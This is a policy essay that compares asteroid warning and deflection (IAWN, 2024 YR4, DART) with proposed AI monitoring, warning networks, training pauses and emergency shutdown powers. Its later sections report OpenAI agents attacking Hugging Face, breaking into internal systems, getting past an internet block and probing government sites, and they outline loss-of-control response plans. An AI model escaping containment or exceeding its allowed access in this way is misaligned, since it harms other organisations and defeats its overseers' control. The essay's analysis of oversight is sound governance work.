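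Asteroid scores are also easy to trust because the observations are public and more than one centre calculates the probability. Anthropic has partly matched this by letting METR check its figures and publish a disagreement. Its policy now requires an outside review when a report covers models past the research threshold and leaves out important evidence. The reviewer still depends on Anthropic's data. The company also made its November announcement deep in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate statement in its newsroom.

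The hardest thing to copy from asteroid monitoring is a scale that the party being rated doesn't control. Anthropic's board can change the company's own scale after consulting the trust. According to its public change log, Anthropic clarified the research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May. In May 2025, the same month it first applied a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed their security requirements so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Some changes were clearly improvements, such as the April clarification, which settled whether "doubling" meant faster progress or more productive researchers. But outsiders can't easily tell an improvement from a convenient adjustment when the company that has to meet the standard also writes it.

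Caputo and colleagues think that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic says in its own policy that third parties would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. But governments can also move a threshold for convenience, especially if they want their own country's companies to win. Whoever sets the levels, it would help to apply a new definition only to models whose training has not begun, and to publish each model's result under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

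## How an asteroid warning crosses borders

NASA publishes its list of possible impacts, but a country without a space agency may have nobody who reads it. Since 2013, astronomers and the United Nations have had a system for warning every government, which they first used in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The system worked, although no treaty required anyone to send the warning and a single office at NASA did much of the work.

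### Two groups that cannot give orders

In 2013 the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where governments discuss space law and cooperation, endorsed recommendations for dealing with asteroid threats. The General Assembly welcomed them that December. The recommendations led to two groups: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which tracks threatening objects and sends out warnings, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which advises on missions to inspect or deflect them.

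IAWN's members include space agencies, observatories and independent astronomers. IAWN had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025 (IAWN, 2025) and 81 members by that October (SMPAG, *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, 2025). Its guidelines normally require applicants to show that they already contribute something substantial, such as regular, high-quality measurements from an approved observing station (IAWN, *Summary*, 2026). SMPAG consists mainly of space agencies and reached 20 members when Spain joined in October 2025. ESA chairs it until the end of 2027, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) is its secretariat.

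The legal scholar Christopher Johnson explains in *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (2025) that the UN gives IAWN no money and that SMPAG's members pay for their own work. Even small costs can be a problem. Funding for the coordinator of SMPAG's legal working group ran out in August 2024, and SMPAG's chair was still looking for more six months later, according to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

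SMPAG's terms of reference create no obligations, and its recommendations do not bind even its members. IAWN can describe a danger but cannot order a country to evacuate a city or an observatory to point a telescope. These limits make both groups easy to join, because a government gives up nothing by taking part.

### What triggers a notice

The two groups have agreed in advance when each should act:

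- IAWN warns of any possible impact with a probability above 1% if the object is larger than about 10 metres.
- Countries in danger should start planning on the ground when the probability passes 10%.
- SMPAG starts to consider space missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

If the calculations are right and IAWN sends each notice as soon as the probability of impact passes 1%, about 99 in every 100 notices will be false alarms. This is acceptable because a notice takes very few resources and gives governments years to prepare for the rare asteroid that will hit Earth. Evacuation plans take more, so it makes sense to wait for a higher probability before making them.

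### Two months with 2024 YR4

ATLAS, the NASA-funded survey, discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed Earth at a distance of about 850,000 km. Three centres (NASA's, ESA's and the Italian service NEODyS) separately calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Their figures were within 20% of one another but fell on either side of the boundary between levels 0 and 1 on the Torino scale, which rates impact risk for the public from 0 to 10. ESA's centre and NEODyS put the asteroid at level 1 and NASA's put it at 0, as Borzych recounts in NASA's review of the case. NASA's centre raised it to level 1 within days.

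In January the probability kept rising. At one point NASA's centre estimated it at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA's centre at 0.99%. By 27 January all three estimates were above 1%.

Kelly Fast was both NASA's acting planetary defense officer and IAWN's coordinator. On the evening of 28 January she notified NASA's leaders and other parts of the US government, including the emergency management agency and the State Department. She added, "This is not an exercise", because the notice could have been mistaken for part of an exercise SMPAG was running with an imaginary asteroid. About a day later she sent IAWN's first real warning to SMPAG and UNOOSA, which passed it to all UN member states on 30 January.

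IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) is short, and an official could get the main points from the table at the top. It put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. An impact would be somewhere along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia, and could cause blast damage up to 50 km away. The notice warned that the probability might climb to a few tens of per cent by April, though it was more likely to fall below 1%.

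On 4 February IAWN's steering committee met in Vienna and decided that IAWN would send another notice if the probability passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see. SMPAG met over the next two days and decided it was too early to recommend a mission.

The probability of impact peaked on 18 February, when NASA's centre put it at 3.1%, ESA's at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. New observations brought it below 1% within about two days, but IAWN waited for more data before sending the all-clear on 24 February. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the probability at 0.004%.

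The same observations left a small chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, and by June 2025 that chance had reached 4.3%. IAWN's committee decided in February 2026 that an impact on the Moon does not require a formal alert, though it might require one if people there were in danger. In March 2026 astronomers ruled out that impact too, using images that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken in February (ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026)).

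### What NASA's review found

Borzych was a US Air Force officer working temporarily in NASA's planetary defense office, which ordered his review. He was therefore not independent, but he interviewed 36 specialists and recorded many of their complaints.

He found that the formal notices went out as planned. Analysts and observers shared data quickly, and NASA and ESA coordinated what they told the public. An informal Slack channel that specialists set up on 17 January helped people in different fields work together. The main media error he describes began when a newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites with the line crossing several more countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

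The worst delays came before the formal system had a warning to send. Specialists who compute orbits watch the risk lists, but those who study asteroids' size and composition generally do not. The astronomer Cristina Thomas was using NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii on 2 January, probably the last night it could have observed 2024 YR4. She did not look for the asteroid because she had not heard that it mattered.

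Radar would have been even more valuable because it measures distance very precisely. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December. A specialist there thought a text message by 28 December might have been enough to get a measurement, but nobody knew then that the asteroid was important. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico would have had until about 2 January, but it collapsed in 2020. Farnocchia, of NASA's orbit-computing centre, estimated that within a week of the asteroid's discovery, Arecibo alone could have determined its 2032 position as precisely as other telescopes had by May. That precision might have made a warning unnecessary.

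The calculations also depended on very few people. When wildfires closed NASA's centre in January, Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho, as he had over the holidays. Borzych calls this "critical but singular support" and notes that specialists with these skills are scarce and hard to train.

NASA and IAWN have started to fix the alerts. In April 2025 they tested an automatic alert and a dedicated Slack channel on another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which briefly reached level 1. Asteroids now reach that level two or three times a year, and some specialists expect this to rise to once a month as new telescopes start work. Alerts will have to reach the right people without becoming so routine that they get ignored.

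### Why rivals take part

At the Vienna meeting, an astronomer from Moscow sat on IAWN's steering committee and two scientists from China's national observatories attended in person. China's space agency took part in both of SMPAG's meetings in 2025. The Russian and Ukrainian space agencies belong to SMPAG, but neither attended those meetings.

Cooperation is easy partly because secrecy would achieve little. Johnson thinks amateur astronomers would be unlikely to keep a threat quiet. The impact probability for 2024 YR4 was already on public websites when the UN sent its circular. The circular was useful mainly because it gave every government the same figures at the same time, from a source they had agreed to listen to.

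No country gains from an asteroid impact. A government may even have a selfish reason to warn a rival that might otherwise mistake the explosion for an attack. Johnson notes that many witnesses to the Chelyabinsk explosion in 2013 first took it for a nuclear strike, presumably by the United States.

Finally, the United States pays for most of the searching, so other countries receive the warnings for little or nothing. This dependence on one country is also the system's biggest weakness. For 2024 YR4, NASA funded the telescope that found the asteroid, one of the three centres that calculated its risk, and the people who coordinated the response. When the probability passed 1%, Fast needed approval from Nicola Fox, the head of NASA's science directorate, before she could send the UN notice. Fox gave it within a day, but an official who feared embarrassment or a public panic could have taken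 much longer.

Europe could cover part of the loss if NASA withdrew. ESA and NEODyS already calculate impact risks independently, and Japan's space agency got similar results for 2024 YR4 with its own software. But replacing NASA's survey telescopes would take years and a lot of money, and no other member of IAWN has promised to do it.

### Does anyone have a duty to warn?

There is no threshold at which one state is legally required to warn another about an asteroid. NASA's internal policy requires it to notify other US agencies but gives its planetary defense office broad discretion over when. IAWN's 1% rule is an agreement among its members about how they will work. UNOOSA passes on what it receives but cannot make a government report anything.

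Johnson concludes that states have no formal duty under general international law to track asteroids, warn of them or stop them, and he wants an explicit duty to warn. He found only fragments of such a duty in existing law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 tells states to cooperate and to share the results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". It is unclear whether this covers an astronomer on the ground, and a state could easily claim that sharing was not feasible. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state should have warned foreign ships about a minefield in its waters, because of "elementary considerations of humanity". But people had laid those mines, and an asteroid is a natural object that belongs to nobody.

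He also worries that nobody would be clearly in charge in a real emergency. The 2024 YR4 case does little to settle whether he is right, because the danger was gone within weeks and nobody had to decide on an expensive response. It is good evidence that governments and agencies will share an impact probability when sharing is easy. A 30% chance of hitting one country would be a harder test, especially if that country distrusted the people who calculated it.

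The minefield ruling may fit AI better than it fits asteroids. Like a mine, an AI system running in a data centre is a human-made danger inside a state's territory that the state may know about when its neighbours do not. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious harm. But lawyers still dispute exactly what that principle requires, and the argument is mainly about a state's duty to regulate. A duty to tell other countries what its regulators have found would have to be much more specific.

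### The international AI bodies

Four international efforts do some of the work that an AI version of IAWN would need.

| Body | Who takes part | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government bodies from nine countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Guidance on how to test AI |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries | A long review of the evidence |
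| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts, including Americans and Chinese, who serve in a personal capacity | Reports and short briefs |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | A yearly discussion |

The network of government evaluators is the closest to IAWN in its technical work. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes but dropped "safety" from its name a year later, when Britain became its coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). In July 2026 members met in Seoul as they completed their first joint guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose a test, draw out a model's best performance and make results comparable. Astronomers did something similar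 when they agreed on a standard format for reporting positions.

Common methods do not give every member access to the same models. Each member's access depends on its own laws and on what developers allow, and some of what it sees will be confidential. In an essay for the network, Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible about how a test worked, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. CAISI, the American member, had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026. China, which produces the best open-weight models, is not a member, so the network has no official partner there.

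The International AI Safety Report has broader support but is slower. The February 2026 edition has 220 pages and cites 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report is useful to a minister who wants to know which fears evidence supports. But it came out before the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, which the best models had nearly mastered by September.

The UN panel can respond more quickly. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 with a strictly scientific and non-political mandate (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel presented its *Preliminary Report* in July at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

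In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but neither did it treat its uncertainty as reassuring.

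The brief came out about two months after Hugging Face and OpenAI made the attack public. That is quick for a review (NASA's review of 2024 YR4 took about as long), but it would be slow for a warning. In July, governments had no equivalent of IAWN's short notice to give them an agreed account of what had happened and who might be at risk.

The panel also has to keep the trust of governments that disagree about AI. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies lose authority if they fail to balance independence with political legitimacy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests this will be hard. An American and a Chinese scientist can sign the same report without committing their governments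 to share anything.

### A modest warning network for AI

The evaluators' network could become something like IAWN if its members, who already share test methods, also agreed on triggers for issuing a single notice. The triggers could be events, since nobody can calculate impact probabilities for AI. For example, members might agree to send a notice if someone steals a frontier model, or if a model escapes its developer's control and reaches other people's computers. They might also send one if two members, testing separately, find that a model would substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Requiring two results would follow IAWN's practice of waiting until its centres agree.

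The triggers would have to be fairly strict. If the network sent notices about every incident like the 80 or more that OpenAI allegedly acknowledged, governments would soon stop reading them. IAWN sent its first real warning more than eleven years after the UN endorsed it, which is one reason governments paid attention.

The notice could closely follow IAWN's. It would state what had happened, how sure the evaluators were, who might be affected and when to expect an update. The network would promise in advance to send a final notice, so that governments did not stay on alert after the danger had passed. Because technical details might help someone repeat an attack, the network could send every government a short version and give the details only to those who had to fix the problem.

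The obvious objection is that states will hide their AI capability because it is a source of power. A government that reports what its country's best model can do also tells its rivals how far ahead it is. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers, as the UN panel found (The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the* (2026)), so the two countries with the most to report are also each other's main competitors.

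This objection is strongest for military systems and for models that companies have not released. It is much weaker for released models, because companies already advertise what these can do and foreign evaluators can test them without asking. It is also weaker when an AI system has already caused trouble abroad. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, China would discover the attack anyway and might assume that the US government had ordered it. A quick, honest notice could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as an asteroid warning could. But a government could also launch a deliberate attack and then claim that its AI had escaped, so the victim would want evidence such as activity logs.

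The treaty on reporting nuclear accidents suggests that states will accept a duty to warn even about a technology they consider strategic. They agreed on it in 1986, within months of the Chernobyl disaster, and it requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border. It does not require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons. It also helped that radiation is hard to hide. Swedish instruments had detected it before the Soviet Union admitted that anything was wrong. States might accept a similar treaty for AI that requires them to report civilian incidents that spread abroad but exempts military systems. That would leave out some of the most dangerous systems, but it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

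An AI network would also depend on the United States, and more money would not change that. Europe can calculate an asteroid's orbit if NASA's centre closes, but it cannot test an unreleased American model unless the developer cooperates or a law compels it to. Including China would be even harder, though IAWN's membership rules offer one way to start. Observatories join based on the quality of their measurements, without their governments having to settle anything else first. An AI network could likewise admit Chinese laboratories that publish careful tests of released models, and leave the question of secret models until its members have some experience of working together.

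## From warning to action

Governments heard about 2024 YR4 within days of its impact probability passing 1%, but nobody had a spacecraft ready to send. Engineers know roughly how to move an asteroid of that size, and NASA has moved one once, but they would need years of notice and someone with the authority to start. AI developers can respond to a bad test result much faster, by holding back a model or stopping its training, but so far they have mostly done so voluntarily.

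### Moving an asteroid

On 26 September 2022 NASA flew its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a danger to Earth. NASA chose a pair to get a result quickly. A slight change in an asteroid's path around the Sun can take years to measure, but astronomers could time Dimorphos's orbits of Didymos by watching the pair dim whenever one passed in front of the other.

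DART weighed about 580 kg and hit the asteroid Dimorphos at roughly 6 km per second. Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds and expected about ten minutes. The actual change was 33 minutes. Much of the extra push came from rock that the impact threw off, which drove the asteroid in the opposite direction, as exhaust drives a rocket.

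Another asteroid might not react as strongly. Scientists estimated that rock thrown off by the impact had multiplied DART's push by about 3.6, but the figure could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9 because they did not know Dimorphos's mass. ESA launched the Hera spacecraft in October 2024 to measure that mass. Hera was due to reach Dimorphos in late 2026, and should also show whether DART left a crater or changed the shape of the whole asteroid.

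A push like DART's is tiny, so it has to come early:

shift = change in speed × time

Suppose that ten years (about 315 million seconds) before an impact, a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by 1 cm per second. Multiplying the speed change by the time gives a shift of a little over 3,000 km along the asteroid's path, which is less than Earth's radius. The real shift is larger because a forward push puts the asteroid into a slightly bigger orbit, which takes longer to complete, so the asteroid falls further behind on every lap. Over several orbits the shift grows to about three times that figure, or 9,500 km, which would usually be enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. With only a year's notice, the push would have to be at least ten times as hard.

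DART changed Dimorphos's speed by about 0.27 cm per second. A 90-metre asteroid of similar rock would have about a fifth of the mass, so the same impact would change its speed by about 1.3 cm per second. This fits simulations from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* reports that these simulations suggest one DART-like spacecraft could deflect a 90-metre asteroid with ten years to spare.

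### What anyone could have sent to 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 eight years before its possible impact and at first knew only that it was between 40 and 90 metres across. At the same density, a 90-metre asteroid would have eleven times the mass of a 40-metre one. 2024 YR4 was also about to fade from view until 2028, and waiting for it to reappear would have halved the time left for a mission.

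Planners considered using several spacecraft already in space to look at the asteroid sooner, including Hera and Japan's Hayabusa2, but none suited the job. NASA's Lucy came closest. Its team thought it might be able to photograph the asteroid, at considerable cost and risk, but Borzych reports that telescopes on the ground could improve the orbit estimate just as much within a month.

Brent Barbee, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, led a study of a new mission to the asteroid, which in theory could have launched in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027. He concluded that such a quick response was not possible with existing technology. Nobody ordered formal mission planning, because the danger passed first.

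If the danger had remained, one spacecraft like DART might have been enough to deflect a small asteroid on course for a glancing blow. A larger asteroid, or one heading for a more central hit, would have required several spacecraft or a nuclear bomb. Livermore's research suggests that a one-megaton explosion near a 100-metre asteroid could vaporise it. However, a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space, and a rocket carrying a bomb would alarm other nuclear powers. Patrick Michel, Hera's lead scientist, told Scientific American that a mission was feasible but would have left no room for error.

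Politics might have caused trouble too. The line of possible impact sites never crossed the United States, which has done the most work on deflection. Some specialists wondered whether the US government would have helped freely or demanded something in return.

### Who would be in charge?

In October 2008 Congress gave the White House science office two years to write a policy for warning federal agencies and emergency services about an asteroid threat. The office also had to recommend an agency that would protect the country from an approaching asteroid and run a deflection campaign if necessary, according to the U.S. Code's *Developing policy and recommending responsible Federal agency* (2010).

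John Holdren, the office's director, wrote to Congress on 15 October 2010, exactly two years after the law passed, although Garretson (2021) wrote in *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* that five presidential administrations had "failed to respond". *White House Specifies Agency Responsibilities for NEO Threats* summarises Holdren's plan for warnings. NASA would tell the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which would warn state and local officials, and the State Department would notify other countries. NASA followed much the same plan for 2024 YR4.

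Holdren seems to have been vaguer about deflection. According to *U.S. Must Be Ready to Meet Asteroid Threat*, he wanted NASA to keep leading efforts to improve detection and "perhaps" deflection. That makes NASA responsible for preparation but doesn't settle who would decide to launch, or who would take charge if the only option were a nuclear weapon, which NASA does not have. Garretson is therefore wrong that nobody replied, but he has a point about deflection, which is the harder half of the question.

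Nine days before Holdren's letter, a task force had urged NASA to create a planetary defense office with about $250 million a year and to test deflecting an asteroid, according to Scientific American's *NASA to lead global asteroid response*. NASA set up the office in 2016 and flew the test in 2022.

### What the exercises rehearse

American agencies had held five exercises with imaginary asteroids by 2024. In the 2024 exercise, which SciTechDaily describes, astronomers had found an asteroid, perhaps several hundred metres across, with a 72% chance of hitting Earth in 14 years. It might hit North America, southern Europe or North Africa. Astronomers then couldn't observe it for seven months because it was too close to the Sun. Nearly 100 people spent two days deciding what to do, including whether to pay for a spacecraft before they knew if they needed one.

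It is harder to find out what the exercises have changed. The 2024 exercise included international experts for the first time. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* page lists an emergency response working group that dates from 2015, two years after the first exercise, though the timing does not prove a connection. Less than a year after officials had practised with an asteroid that disappeared from view, it looked as though 2024 YR4 might do the same. They handled the warnings well, but Barbee's study found that a quick mission was still not feasible. The exercises seem to have done more to improve communication than to make spacecraft available, which is unsurprising for two-day discussions.

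### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued against building a deflection system before anyone needed it. Whoever could push an asteroid away from Earth might push another towards it, and they thought this danger might be greater than the natural one. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* traces the idea to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox.

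Founders Pledge, which regards asteroids as slow and clumsy weapons, replies that deflecting one is much easier than aiming it. A defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth, whereas an attacker has to make it hit, probably in a particular country. The earlier estimate supports this, since a push of 1 cm per second ten years ahead moves an asteroid by less than the width of Earth. An attacker with something like DART would therefore first have to find an asteroid that was already going to miss very narrowly.

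Sagan and Ostro also worried about madmen, who might not care where an asteroid landed. Founders Pledge answers that such people could make a pathogen for far less money. It accepts that the danger could grow if people settle other planets and start moving asteroids routinely, but its case is convincing for now.

The dilemma applies to deflecting asteroids but not to searching for them, because a telescope can't change an asteroid's path. AI monitoring, by contrast, can add to the danger it is meant to detect. Engineers can use a good test of a dangerous ability to check whether training has improved that ability. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are as useful to an attacker as to an evaluator, and other groups can learn from a published result that a goal is within reach.

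A test can also do damage directly, as when OpenAI's cybersecurity test led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models also broke into parts of the company's own research systems.

Founders Pledge's reply is not very reassuring here, because a model works quickly and anyone who has it can copy and reuse it. But developers already measure the abilities they want to sell, so they learn little from outside tests of coding or mathematics that would help them build something dangerous. The risk is mainly in tests for weapons and cyberattacks. Evaluators can still warn officials while keeping those tasks secret, publishing the result without the method, and assuming that a model will try to escape its test environment.

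### What a developer can do with a warning

The mildest response is to delay a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

A developer can also restrict who gets a model. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to a handful of partners. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with each customer approved individually, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Restricting access gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before criminals can use the same model to find them.

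Neither step helps if a model causes trouble inside the company, as one of the models in the Hugging Face attack did before its release. The developer then has to restrict its own use of the model or stop training. In August OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of one kind of training and was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

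A broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, covering the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Experimental models had got past a block on internet access, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The public learned of the pause several days after it began, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to pause again.

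OpenAI described its new controls on 18 November. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also order a halt that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI monitors every internal use of a model with access to tools (EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

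These controls are useful, and the pause shows that a leading developer can stop for eleven days and survive. But a fast halt helps only if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI had noticed irregular activity two months before the Hugging Face attack became public. The pause also dealt with a fault that engineers could repair. Eleven days would not be enough if nobody knew how to correct a model's goals, and the company would face growing pressure to restart.

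OpenAI acknowledges that pausing alone puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. It has proposed that developers agree on thresholds and prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not said where the first threshold would be.

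### Who could stop a company that refused?

In the United States, it is unclear whether anyone could act on a warning about an AI model. An executive order from June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary and officials have no power under the order to block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

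In practice the White House has gone further. By July it was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although an official denied that the government approved releases. By October this had become a licensing system, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The administration had not published its rules, so outsiders did not know which models they covered.

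A company might obey informal pressure because it wants government contracts or fears retaliation. If it refused, the president would need a law to compel it. Legal writers at Lawfare consider the Defense Production Act of 1950 a more plausible basis for compulsory vetting than two other laws they examined. The act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. However, Congress wrote it with steel mills and tank factories in mind, and it fits a dispute about AI safeguards awkwardly. Congress also has to keep renewing it.

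Several proposals would give officials clearer powers. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In November California's government recommended stronger state oversight, and more proposals followed in Congress. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticised the November proposals, none of which had become law at the time, for not making clear what evidence would justify a shutdown. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but it can't stop a company from training one in California.

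A good argument against giving officials a vague power to halt AI is that a president could use a safety emergency to punish a company for its politics. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's existing power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. Defining in advance what evidence justifies a halt, and letting a court review the order quickly, would reduce that danger. It is just as likely that the person who holds the power would not want to use it, which would make it of little use. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

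### Plans for losing control

Researchers have recently begun to plan for what to do if prevention fails. In 2025, RAND, a policy research organisation, published work on emergency preparedness. The same year, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, produced a playbook for loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on both.

He uses the International AI Safety Report's narrow definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The attack on Hugging Face would not meet it. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. For an AI system that deliberately resists, he recommends that officials be able to escalate from isolating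 a few computers to shutting down networks and data centres. The last resort is to cut off electricity or industrial production, which could itself kill many people.

After stopping the system, responders would have to find and remove any hidden copies of it before relaxing their measures, because those copies would restart once the power came back. Gruetzemacher also wants governments to protect food, medicine and electricity supplies in advance. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, because it would do less harm.

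Some of this is speculative, since nobody has faced such an incident, but circuit breakers and backup supplies would be useful in ordinary emergencies too. The plan deliberately leaves out how to detect a loss of control and confirm that it is real. Shutting down a country's data centres because of a false alarm would do enormous damage, so a government would need monitoring it could trust before using the stronger measures.

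In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries prepare an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions they would need to halt dangerous AI development together. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments intervene. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely could still want the ability to stop. But any system capable of enforcing a worldwide halt would need intrusive inspections, and governments would have to agree to them before they agreed that a halt was necessary.

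### Should monitoring wait for a response?

The asteroid search is good evidence that watching for a danger is worthwhile even before anyone can stop it. Congress asked for the search in 1998, 24 years before NASA showed that it could move an asteroid. In the meantime, astronomers found nearly all the largest asteroids and worked out that none was on course to hit Earth soon. A warning would also have let the people of Chelyabinsk protect themselves by staying away from their windows, even if nobody could have deflected the asteroid.

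The sceptic has a better case with AI, because finding a dangerous ability in a model protects nobody until someone acts, and it may encourage a rival to build the same thing. But waiting would still be a mistake, because developers can already delay a release or stop a training run if they know something is wrong. Legislators who want to give officials emergency powers also need to know what tests can detect before they can define what would trigger those powers.

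Governments probably won't have 24 years between starting to monitor AI and first testing a response, as they did with asteroids. Astronomers had almost eight years' notice of the possible impact of asteroid 2024 YR4, but OpenAI's models went from irregular activity to a break-in at another company in about two months. Governments will therefore have to build the monitoring and the response at the same time.

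Officials and AI executives could start by copying the asteroid exercises, which are cheap and do not require a new law. They could spend two days on an imaginary case in which tests show that a model is dangerous and its developer refuses to stop training. The exercise would show whether any of them had the authority to make the developer stop.
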